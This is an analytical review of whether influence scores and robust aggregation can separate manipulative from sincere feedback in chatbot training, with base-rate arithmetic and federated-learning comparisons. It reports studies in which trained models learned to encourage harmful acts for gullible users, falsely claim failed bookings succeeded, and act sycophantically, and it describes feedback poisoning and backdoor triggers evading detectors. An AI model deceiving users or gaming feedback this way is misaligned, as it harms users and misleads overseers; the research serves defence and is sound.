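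Careless clicking is insincere in a sense, because the vote doesn't reflect an opinion, but the person isn't trying to change anything. It can still have a large effect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined inconsistent annotators in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Their inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so it didn't cancel out as random noise would. Some of these annotators may have been torn rather than careless, but neither is malicious.

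A prank can meet the whole definition. A student might vote up every answer that contains a pun on his teacher's name, hoping the chatbot will repeat it to his classmates. He wants to change what others see, passes his votes off as ordinary ratings, and doesn't think the pun answers his questions. "Malicious" sounds too strong for him, and the provider may well decide to do nothing, but he is manipulating the model. If he instead votes for one pun because it made him laugh, he is rating the joke sincerely.

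An open campaign is different. Suppose an animal welfare group publicly asks its members to vote down answers that recommend factory-farmed meat. The members want to change the model for everyone, but they say so, and they mean their votes. They are not malicious. The provider still has to decide how much their votes should count, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for consulting raters that bear on this:

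- If raters are there to extend the designers' own judgement, the provider can ignore campaign votes that depart from it.
- If raters supply independent evidence about some fact, a thousand coordinated votes are worth much less than a thousand separate ones.
- If raters have authority to decide as representatives of the public, a campaign is ordinary politics, although its members may not be representative.

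The provider can give the campaign little weight for any of these reasons without treating its members as suspects. Suspicion would be reasonable if the organizers told members to hide their involvement and vote down answers they thought were good.

### Exaggerating a sincere preference

The most difficult case is a user who exaggerates a sincere preference to give it more influence. For example, a diner who thinks a restaurant deserves three stars may give it one star to pull down its 4.6 average.

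*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can succeed when a model learns from several people. In one of its examples, an answer has two features, which could be plain wording and references to sources. A person's benefit from the answer is the sum of the features, each multiplied by the weight that the person gives it. User 1 cares only about plain wording, with weights (1, 0), and user 2 cares only about sources, with weights (0, 1). Answer A has features (1/2, 1/2), and answer B has (3/4, 0). The training method infers people's weights from their votes and picks the answer with the larger total benefit under those weights.

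| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| User 1, voting truthfully | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| User 2, voting truthfully | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 3/4 |
| User 1, voting as if he disliked sources | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total with user 1 exaggerating | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both vote truthfully, the method picks A. If user 1 votes as though his weights were (1, −1), it picks B. His real benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, user 2's falls from 1/2 to 0, and the real total falls from 1 to 3/4. He can do this without stating any numbers, by repeatedly choosing the answer with fewer sources when two answers are equally plain, although he doesn't mind sources.

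Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a much worse case, in which one strategic person makes the outcome almost arbitrarily bad for the group by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. They also prove that any method under which nobody can gain by misreporting will, in the worst case, give a group of k people at most 1/k of the best achievable total benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues remove the gain from exaggeration by reducing each person's preferences to a for-or-against vote on each question, which discards how strongly people feel.

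It isn't clear that an exaggerator is malicious. Some of his votes are insincere and he hides this, but he may only want better answers for himself, and other people's answers change because everyone shares the model. The diner is closer to the promoter, because the diner wants to change the average that others see. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic agents once they understand how a platform combines their votes, which suggests that the method of combining votes is as much at fault as the voter. The provider would also have difficulty identifying an exaggerator, since a user who really disliked sources would vote the same way.

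### Two accounts with identical logs

Suppose Anna buys a mattress from the promoter's brand and her back pain goes away. She asks the chatbot about back pain and sleep, votes up answers that name the brand, and votes down those that recommend a competitor she tried and disliked. By coincidence, the promoter sends the same prompts at the same times, receives the same answers and casts the same votes. Apart from the account numbers, the provider's logs for the two accounts are identical, even though only Anna's votes are sincere.

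Any detection method that computes a score from the logs alone gives identical logs the same score, so it can't separate Anna from the promoter. This includes influence scores, because her votes and his change the model by the same amount, apart from chance differences between training runs. A better attribution method or more computing power wouldn't help, because the logs don't contain the information needed to tell them apart. Flagging at random does no better. If a method flags such logs with probability p, it wrongly flags Anna with probability p and misses the promoter with probability 1 − p, so these two error probabilities always add up to 1.

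Two real accounts will rarely match so exactly, but a similar limit applies when sincere and manipulative logs overlap only in part. Let s(x) be the probability that a sincere account produces log x, and m(x) the probability that a manipulating account does. For any method that uses only the logs,

$$\text{share of sincere accounts flagged} \;+\; \text{share of manipulating accounts missed} \;\ge\; \sum_x \min\{s(x),\,m(x)\}.$$

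For each possible log x, the method either flags it, which adds s(x) to the share of sincere users flagged, or doesn't, which adds m(x) to the share of manipulators missed. The sum of the two shares is lowest when the method adds the smaller value for every log, and that lowest sum is the overlap. If the overlap is 0.3, a method that misses 10% of manipulators has to flag at least 20% of sincere users.

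A clumsy manipulator's log has little in common with honest users' logs. If the promoter votes on mattresses four hundred times a week, no real customer resembles him, and the logs are enough to raise suspicion. But he can choose what his log looks like, and Anna can't be expected to adjust hers to look less like his. If he copies an honest user with rare needs, he also gets that user's influence, though he must then limit himself to votes that such a user might plausibly cast.

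The provider has a reason to separate the two accounts even if they have the same effect. Anna's vote is evidence that an answer helped somebody, and so some evidence that it will help others, while the promoter's vote is evidence only that somebody paid him. With hired annotators, a company could check for feedback like the promoter's through contracts, performance tests or questions with known answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that these checks are infeasible with ordinary, anonymous users.

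### Harm from sincere feedback

A provider might narrow the flag to accounts whose influence makes the model worse. This would exclude the pharmacist, but it would still flag sincere people, because a model can learn to do harm from honest approval.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on thumbs up and down from users simulated by other language models. In one set-up, the users talked to the chatbot as they might to a therapist, and some said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Most users gave good ratings for sensible advice, but a "gameable" minority gave good ratings for encouragement. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in conversations with them and gave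 appropriate advice to everyone else. It relied on cues in the users' background descriptions, some of which suggested that a person was gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain cue, and note that it arose "without requiring malicious attacker intent". When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

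A second set-up involved booking tickets with a tool that failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. A user who gives a thumbs up to this claim sincerely believes she has a ticket. The team then used another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. The false claims stopped, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

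Williams and colleagues list four reasons why user feedback may encourage harm: people like validation, they overlook long-term effects, they often can't see what the chatbot did, and some steer it towards harm on purpose. Only the last is malicious, and a ranking by influence doesn't separate it from the other three. In the therapy set-up, the gameable users might well rank as the most influential on harmful answers. Discounting their votes could make the model safer, but treating them as suspects would mean accusing the people the model was harming.

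These users were simulated, and the scenarios made harmful answers unusually rewarding. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or by writing someone's private messages word for word. Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs up at an above-average rate. The study mostly measured potential harm, and even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in a wider sample.

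OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025, trained partly on user votes, had the same problem at a much larger scale. OpenAI believes the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the new version before launch seemed to like it, and the company's automated tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Nothing in either statement suggests that a few accounts had an unusual effect, so a ranking of accounts would probably have missed the cause.

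Feedback can also be malicious without having high influence. The promoter is still dishonest if his votes fail to move the model. A more capable manipulator can spread his votes over many accounts so that each account has little influence.

### Planted patterns and natural ones

A manipulator's votes may not leave an artificial-looking pattern in the training data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that backdoor attacks on image classifiers don't necessarily leave one. In these attacks, the attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images. For example, he might add a small red square to a few pictures and label them all "dog". The trained model then classifies a horse correctly, but calls it a dog if someone adds a red square.

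A trigger doesn't have to look suspicious, as a red square does. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. Cats in hats are unusual but plausible. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the model's prediction towards "cat".

Khaddaj and colleagues' second example involves no attacker during training. Because of the pictures labelled "tennis ball" in the original ImageNet, adding a small tennis ball to another image can make a model classify the whole image as a tennis ball. The model responds to the ball much as it would to a planted trigger. They conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell planted triggers from natural features.

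Statisticians do have methods for finding planted data points, but these depend on knowing roughly what honest data look like, for instance that they follow a bell curve. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that almost no such description exists for images. There is presumably none for everything people might sincerely want from a chatbot either. They identify four assumptions on which existing defences depend, and a way for each to fail:

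- Planted examples stand apart from clean ones in the model's internal representations. An attacker who knows about the defence can design examples that don't.
- The trigger has a recognizable form, such as a small size. A hat doesn't fit this description.
- Training on planted examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. Attacks that keep the correct labels can violate this.
- Common features are enough for good accuracy, and each appears in more examples than the attacker can plant. Khaddaj and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and cite Feldman's work on the long tail.

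If a provider applied these to votes, sincere users with rare needs would cause problems for at least two of them. The dialect speaker's votes may well differ from most others, and very few votes reflect what the pharmacist knows about his drug.

### Is the planted pattern the strongest?

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define the strength of a feature φ as

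$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k),$$

where g_φ(k) is the model's average performance on examples with the feature when k other examples with it are in the training set. Strength is therefore a kind of influence, the gain from adding one more example. An attack has to take the model from ignoring the trigger to obeying it within a limited number of examples, so at some point one more example must make a large difference.

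The resulting defence worked well on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each of eight attacks, the team trained 100,000 models on random parts of the data to estimate how images affected one another. They then removed the images with the highest scores, usually the top 10%, and trained a new model. In one attack, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 20% to 85%. Across the eight, accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. But in three of the attacks, only 1.5% of the training images were planted, so at least 85% of the removed images were legitimate. That may be acceptable when the data are photographs, but mistakes in flagging accounts affect people.

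The assumption initially failed for one attack, in which 5% of the images were planted. Even a random half of the data contained so many planted images that one more made no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. A planted image then had only a 61% chance of scoring above a clean one, compared with 50% for guessing. Using 30% of the data for each model raised this to 99%. Votes can be redundant in the same way, as with the account whose ten nearly identical votes each seem to have no effect.

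Rare but natural features are a more serious problem. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because adding one picture of it quickly improves accuracy on that breed, whereas adding another picture with grass in it changes little. This doesn't directly contradict their assumption, since they compare the trigger only with features that appear in the same number of examples, so a breed with 5 pictures can still be stronger than a trigger with 750.

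But an attacker can plant as few examples as the rare breed has. Suppose the feedback contains 20 sincere votes about a rare drug and 20 planted votes about an obscure mattress brand, and the vote-averaging model starts with the same estimate and the same number of earlier votes for both. If all 40 votes are thumbs up, each additional vote moves the two estimates equally, so the two patterns have the same strength at every step. The assumption requires the planted pattern to be stronger by some margin, so it fails here. The defender also doesn't know how many examples the attacker planted, so the algorithm tries a range of sizes, and at the small ones it may well pick out the pharmacist's votes.

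Khaddaj and colleagues answer cases like this by arguing that a natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor, so a defence has no reason to single out the trigger. This is sensible when the goal is to protect a classifier, because an attacker can exploit a naturally occurring tennis ball as easily as a planted hat. It doesn't apply to flagging accounts, because the provider has good reason to care whether a strong pattern comes from a pharmacist or a promoter.

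Their argument doesn't rule out detection. It rests on examples from images, not a general proof, and it applies only when the defender assumes nothing about the data or the attack. It also covers only what a defender can learn from the training data, so other evidence, such as a record of the mattress firm's payments, could still distinguish the promoter from Anna.

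## How many innocent accounts an influence flag catches

Some sincere accounts look just like manipulating ones, so an influence flag will catch innocent people. The share of flagged accounts that are innocent depends heavily on the base rate, or how common manipulation is.

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them are manipulating. Its flag catches 90% of the manipulators and has a false-positive rate of 1%, so it wrongly flags one innocent account in a hundred. It then catches 90 manipulators, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent accounts. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are right, a precision of 0.9%. In general,

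$$\text{precision} = \frac{t\,b}{t\,b + f\,(1-b)},$$

where b is the base rate, t is the share of manipulators caught and f is the false-positive rate.

The flag is informative, because a flagged account has about a 1 in 112 chance of being a manipulator, compared with 1 in 10,000 for accounts overall. But even if the flag caught every manipulator, only 1% of flagged accounts would be manipulators. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or 90 innocent accounts in the million.

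A provider that always flags the top 1% of its one million accounts by influence flags 10,000 accounts. Only 100 manipulators exist, so at least 99% of the flagged accounts are innocent even if the ranking is perfect.

This argument comes from computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies it to software that watches a network for break-ins. Axelsson begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive greatly outnumber the sick ones. He then imagines a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. If the software catches both and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real, but if it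 raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, only about 2% are. His figures were assumptions too, and he called for measurements to replace them.

### How common is manipulative feedback?

The result depends heavily on the base rate. The table uses the same 90% catch rate throughout and the same 1% false-positive rate in all but the last column.

| Manipulators per million accounts | True flags | False flags | Precision | False-positive rate needed for 50% precision |
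|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 0.009% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 10% |

A limited search found no published estimate of how common manipulative feedback is. The nearest figure comes from *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), which studied public use of Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. About 30% of users had adversarial or toxic conversations, defined as those where a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages. The team calls this split relatively arbitrary, and it is based on what people typed, not how they voted. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the answers that users had liked in adversarial conversations, compared with 92% in the rest. Xu and colleagues took the fairly small differences in feedback as a sign that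 much of it may be genuine even when the conversation is hostile.

Ordinary users often disagreed with the crowdworkers as well. In the standard conversations, the crowdworkers approved of 54% of the answers that users had marked as nonsensical. A provider who treated disagreement as a sign of manipulation would suspect many of these users.

Other figures are even less direct. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) tests ways of ignoring "trolls" on data in which half the contributors are trolls, but the experimenters chose that share. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports removing more than 350 annotators for failing quality checks, but it describes the usual problem as working too fast, which is carelessness rather than malice.

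The provider may still need to guard against manipulation when the base rate is low. In the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, the damage depended mainly on the number of planted ratings, so a few manipulators among a million accounts may do harm.

### A detector tested on fifty users

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a detector for unusual voters on a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The detector calculates how surprising each vote is given earlier votes on the same two models, and flags a user whose votes, taken together, are too improbable. The team tested it on 25 users they had identified by hand as anomalous and 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the anomalous users and wrongly flagged one normal user.

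Thirteen of the 14 flags were right, a precision of 93%, but half of the test users were anomalous. With 100 anomalous users in a million, the same error rates would produce 52 true flags and 39,996 false ones, a precision of 0.13%. Chiang and colleagues report a "90% true positive" rate, which seems to refer to the 13 correct flags out of 14. The true-positive rate usually means the share of anomalous users who are flagged, which here is 13 out of 25, or 52%.

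Twenty-five normal users are also far too few to measure the false-positive rates that matter here. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.009%, a provider would have to test about 33,000 accounts known to be innocent and get no false flags.

The anomalous users weren't necessarily malicious either. The team chose them because their prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" typed a hundred times. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing models on scientific questions, uses the same detector, which tests whether a user's ratings fit the pattern of past ratings. A user with rare but sincere preferences can fail that test.

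### Finding planted labels with influence scores

The closest measurement for influence scores comes from Min and colleagues, who planted biased labels in preference data and tried to detect them. They trained a reward model, built on the open model Llama-3-8B, on 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer answer in one experiment, and 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic answer in another. They scored each label by how much it raised the loss on a small validation set of trusted examples, in which the better answer was also the shorter or less sycophantic one.

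The AUC (area under the curve) here is the probability that a randomly chosen planted label scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Influence scores reached an AUC of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. Simpler scores, based on how far a label's answers were from the trusted examples or on the reward model's uncertainty, reached only 0.53 to 0.62. Influence on a well-chosen quantity was therefore a better guide to planted labels than oddity alone.

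AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a method can have a respectable AUC and still have very low precision. The study also reports how many ordinary labels the method flags when it catches 80% of the planted ones, which is enough to calculate the precision.

| | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.711 |
| Planted share of labels | 6.56% | 4.17% |
| False-positive rate with 80% caught | 33.6% | 51.1% |
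| Resulting precision | 14% | 6% |

Even the better detector flagged a third of the ordinary labels, so the 1% false-positive rate in the invented example looks optimistic. With 100 manipulators in a million accounts, the length detector's rates would produce 80 true flags and about 336,000 false ones.

The comparison is rough, because these rates are for single labels and a provider could combine many votes from one account. Some of the ordinary labels were also biased before the experiment, and flags on those count as false positives. But the team knew which bias it was looking for, and the planted labels weren't designed to escape detection.

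Min and colleagues also ranked the original labels, with nothing planted. In the length test, people judged 47 of the 100 labels ranked most harmful to be wrong, against 13 in a random hundred. The gap was smaller in the sycophancy test, where they judged 55 of the top hundred to be wrong, against 33 in a random hundred. The four judges, two of whom co-wrote the study, did not see the original labels.

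The length ranking had a precision of 47% for wrong labels, but its precision for malicious labels may well have been zero, since the mistakes were apparently honest. A provider could do a lot of good by using such a ranking to correct labels, but if it used the ranking to accuse people, every accusation could be false.

### Whose examples count as trusted

These results depended on the validation set. When the team replaced it with examples from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUC for length bias fell from 0.80 to 0.620. The better answer in the new examples was still the shorter one, so they expressed the same preference. The small number of new examples, 145, probably didn't cause the drop, because about 50 examples from the original dataset were enough in a separate test.

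HelpSteer2 differed from the original dataset mainly in its prompts and answers. Its prompts came from people's conversations with ChatGPT and range from a single keyword to long instructions, and a newer model wrote the answers. The original dataset mostly has plain questions. Using a validation set that showed the right preference in a different kind of conversation therefore removed more than half of the method's advantage over guessing.

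When the trusted examples were instead ones where the longer answer was better, the AUC fell to 0.202, which is worse than guessing. A planted label then scored lower than an ordinary one about four times out of five, so the top of the ranking consisted mostly of ordinary labels.

Acting on the scores also improved accuracy on some examples at the expense of others. In the length experiment, the team flipped the highest-scoring 9.84% of labels and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 64% where the shorter answer was better, but fell from 45% to 38% where the longer one was. In this method, "harmful" means detrimental to the model's performance on the validation set.

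Min and colleagues didn't test what happens to users whom the validation set leaves out, but their results suggest that a provider could flag sincere users and miss manipulation on rare topics. Suppose the provider draws its trusted examples only from majority users, and they favour replies in the standard language. The dialect speaker's votes push the reward model the other way, so they may well score as harmful. False flags would then probably fall more heavily on some groups than on others. If the set has no questions about the pharmacist's drug, his votes will probably score close to zero, but so will a planted vote about the same drug.

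The provider could add trusted examples from rare users, but it would need a lot of them. Chiang and colleagues sorted the prompts on their website into 600 topics, the largest of which held only about 1% of prompts. If each topic needed 50 examples, the provider would have to collect 30,000. Even that might not be enough, because a topic such as medicine is much broader than one drug.

### When acting on a flag is justified

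It can make sense for the provider to act on a flag that is usually wrong if manipulation is harmful enough and the response is mild enough.

Let p be the probability that a flagged account is malicious. Let C be the cost of acting against an innocent account, and L the loss that the provider prevents by acting against a malicious one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and prevents an expected loss of pL. It is worthwhile when

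$$pL > (1-p)C, \qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

Suppose L is 200, again an invented number. Holding an innocent account's votes back from training might do 1 unit of harm, so the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. Banning an innocent user might do 100 units, which raises the threshold to 100/300, or about 33%.

In the first example, a flagged account had a 0.9% chance of being malicious, which justifies holding back its votes but not banning its owner. Holding back votes from all 10,089 flagged accounts would cause a loss of 9,999 and prevent a loss of 18,000. Banning them all would prevent the same loss but cause a loss of 999,900. To justify a ban, the provider would need further evidence that is about 56 times as likely to come from a manipulator as from an innocent user.

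The case for holding votes back is also uncertain, because it depends on the unknown base rate of manipulators. With these harms and error rates, holding votes back breaks even at about 56 manipulators per million accounts. If there are only 10 per million, fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct, and holding votes back does more harm than good. Banning accounts based on the flag alone would be justified only if there were at least about 5,500 manipulators per million.

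C should include harm to other people as well as the inconvenience to the account's owner. The dialect speaker may never notice that her votes no longer count, but other people who write as she does could get worse answers. If that brings C to 2, the threshold rises to about 1%, and the flag in the example no longer justifies even holding votes back.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same problem for network security. Acting on every signal is costly when hackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals.

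### The burden of human review

A provider might instead send every flagged account to a human reviewer. Chiang and colleagues checked the votes on their website by asking graduate students to compare pairs of answers and verify the facts with a search engine. Each comparison took three to five minutes on average. If a reviewer checks ten votes per account at four minutes each, the 10,089 flagged accounts take about 6,700 hours, or about 75 hours for every manipulator on the list. One person working full time would need roughly four years to finish.

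Accounts with rare votes would probably take longer to review, because a reviewer has to look up the dosing interval of a drug that few sources discuss, or find someone who can read the dialect. The provider could save time by reviewing only the few hundred accounts with the highest scores. It would then miss more manipulators, and precision would improve only if manipulators tend to score higher than sincere users with rare needs.

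Reviewers also make mistakes. In the same study, two experts who judged the same pairs agreed only 79% of the time in one set and 90% in another, mainly because some questions had no single right answer. A reviewer who checks whether a vote seems right will therefore reject some careful, honest votes. Even if the vote is wrong, the reviewer doesn't know why the person cast it.

Suppose, optimistically, that reviewers recognize 90% of the manipulators they see and wrongly condemn 10% of the innocent users. They would condemn 81 manipulators and about 1,000 innocent users. That is a precision of 7.5%, still far below the 33% needed for a ban. To reach 33%, they could wrongly condemn at most about 1.6% of the innocent users.

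They would have to stay that accurate while clearing about 111 innocent accounts for every manipulator. In a later version of his argument, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson drew on studies of people who monitor alarms in places such as power stations and paper mills. He concluded that most operators would have lost all faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false. A reviewer who has cleared a hundred accounts in a row may well lose faith in the flag in the same way and clear the promoter too.

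## What a model loses when unusual contributors are excluded

The earlier arithmetic used an invented number for the harm that excluding an innocent account does to other people. The closest measurements of this harm come from federated learning, in which many participants each train a copy of a model on their own data and send only the resulting changes, called updates, to a central server. Some participants may be malicious, and because the server doesn't receive their data, they have to be identified from their updates.

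Researchers have designed robust aggregation rules, which combine participants' model updates but discard or shrink those far from the rest. An influence flag instead ranks accounts by how much they changed the trained model. But participants with rare data tend to stand out on both measures, and researchers have studied robust aggregation in much more detail.

### How Krum chooses an update

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that averaging offers no protection, because one malicious participant who knows the other updates can make the average come out as anything he likes. Their alternative, Krum, keeps the single update that is closest to its neighbours. Suppose n participants send updates V₁ to Vₙ, and the server expects at most f of them to be malicious. Each update gets a score:

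$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

Here N(i) is the set of the n − f − 2 updates closest to V_i. The server uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the others. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, for instance n − f of them.

Suppose seven participants each send a number: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 20. The 9 comes from an honest participant with unusual data and the 20 from an attacker. With f = 1, each number's score is the sum of its squared distances to the four nearest others. The 3 has the lowest score, 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, so Krum uses it. The 9 scores 126 and the 20 scores 891, so Multi-Krum, which averages the six lowest-scoring numbers, drops only the 20. But if the attacker sends 6 instead of 20, the 9 has the highest score, so Multi-Krum drops the honest participant's number and keeps the attacker's.

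The proof that Krum works assumes that honest updates come from the same distribution and differ only by chance, which isn't true of a participant with unusual data. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust too. Robustness here means estimating an average accurately despite attackers, and a rule could do that fairly well while ignoring the same honest participant in every round.

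Attackers can also avoid standing out. *Fairis* (2026) points out that an attack can make a model unfair while barely changing its accuracy. The malicious updates then stay within the normal range, so distance-based rules such as Krum, which don't measure fairness, can miss them.

### Rare aeroplanes

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks that train a shared model to mislabel inputs so rare that few honest participants have examples of them. In one case, the rare inputs were photographs of Southwest Airlines planes. The ordinary training data came from CIFAR-10, which contains aeroplanes but none from that airline.

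To see how defences affect honest participants, the team divided the Southwest photographs between the attacker and ten honest participants, who labelled them correctly. Each round included ten of the experiment's 200 participants. Krum never selected an update from anyone with Southwest photographs. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several honest participants with such photographs took part in the same round. If the server draws participants at random, about 80% of the rounds that include any such participant will include only one. A dialect speaker might similarly look less suspicious to a rule like this if the provider happened to compare her with others who write as she does.

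In another test, the team spread the CIFAR-10 photographs evenly over 90 participants and gave one honest participant 588 extra, correctly labelled photographs of WOW Airlines planes. The defence Krum rejected both the attacker and this participant, and the model then performed poorly on WOW planes. With no defence, the model learned from both the honest participant's photographs and the attacker's.

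Wang and colleagues measured the unfairness with a ratio:

$$\text{fairness ratio} = \frac{\text{lowest accuracy on any participant's data}}{\text{highest accuracy on any participant's data}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model is equally accurate for everyone, and 0 means it gets one participant's data entirely wrong. The ratio was lower with Krum than with no defence. The ratio can reveal harm that an average hides. If a model is 90% accurate for 89 participants and 45% accurate for one, the ratio is 0.5, but the average accuracy is still 89.5%.

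Krum's result is partly due to the rule using only one update per round. A rule that picked one of 90 participants at random each round would more likely than not miss any given participant throughout the attack's 50 rounds. Ordinary participants lose little when they are left out, because others have similar photographs, but nobody else had the WOW planes. The Multi-Krum result is better evidence that such rules disfavour unusual contributors, because Multi-Krum accepts several updates per round and still mostly left out the participants with Southwest photographs.

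Wang and colleagues also tested a defence that adds a little random noise to the combined model without screening contributors. It worked against the attack but reduced overall accuracy. As they added more noise, accuracy fell further on Southwest planes than on ordinary planes. A defence can therefore reduce accuracy most on rare cases even when it excludes no one.

### Later work on unusual participants

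In *RAB²-DEF*, Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera (2024) compared their own filter, also called RAB²-DEF, with an older one, DDaBA, in federations that contained both attackers and honest participants with skewed data. DDaBA judges participants by the accuracy of their models, while RAB²-DEF compares which parts of an image each participant's model relies on. When the attackers trained on wrong labels, each filter removed between 4.4 and 5 attackers per round on average. DDaBA also removed about one honest participant with skewed data per round, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for RAB²-DEF.

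On CIFAR-10, the shared model was 85.0% accurate with DDaBA and 85.1% with RAB²-DEF, but for participants with skewed data, accuracy was 75.9% with DDaBA and 88.0% with RAB²-DEF. A developer who checked only the shared model's accuracy would miss this difference. The gap probably overstates what a chatbot user would lose, because the researchers assumed that a discarded participant has to rely on a model trained only on their own data. A chatbot user whose votes no longer count can still use the shared model, and loses only the improvements that their votes and those of similar users would have made.

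Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, came closer to measuring that loss, using medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions. In one test, Malkani trained the shared model without one hospital's data, then measured its accuracy on that hospital's patients. Leaving out the Hungarian hospital from a heart disease model lowered accuracy on its patients by up to 34.4 percentage points. In a skin lesion dataset, the largest drop from leaving out a centre was 42 points. These are the worst cases among many combinations of hospital and rule, and the Hungarian hospital supplied 35% of the training patients, so excluding one chatbot user would surely matter far less.

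The most unusual updates sometimes came from large contributors. On the heart data, robust rules gave less influence to the Swiss hospital, which had only 30 training patients, but on the skin data they discounted the centre that held 53% of the images. The geometric median is a robust rule that picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Compared with plain averaging, it raised accuracy at the smallest skin centre from 76.6% to 91.3%, but lowered the model's overall score from 49.6% to 44.2%. On a cancer survival task, Krum gave the smallest region, Canada, more than four times its equal share of influence, and the model's score fell from 82 to 69. A rule that discounts unusual data may therefore help a small group whose data look typical.

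### Filtering ratings by agreement

Developers who train reward models sometimes use a simpler filter, keeping only the items on which raters agree. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which built a dataset for reward models that handle several media, removed 15% of its samples because annotators couldn't agree on the better answer. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, argues that high agreement scores require removing annotators or labels that diverge from the rest, and that developers then mistake this manufactured consensus for data quality.

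Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested what such filtering does to a model. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to gender-related prompts, including for toxicity on a five-point scale. They then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, processed in five ways, and had another language model score the trained models' answers.

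| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping only unanimous ratings worked worst, possibly because it left so little data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 answers, so only about 260 remained. The amount of data is less likely to explain the gap between averaging and majority vote, since both produce one rating per answer. If three people rate an answer 1, 1 and 5, the 5 has no effect on the majority rating, which is 1, but it raises the average to 2 after rounding.

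The raters' gender also mattered, but less. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on the same number of men's ratings. Neither group is rare, though, so this doesn't show what happens when a developer excludes a small group whose views nobody else shares.

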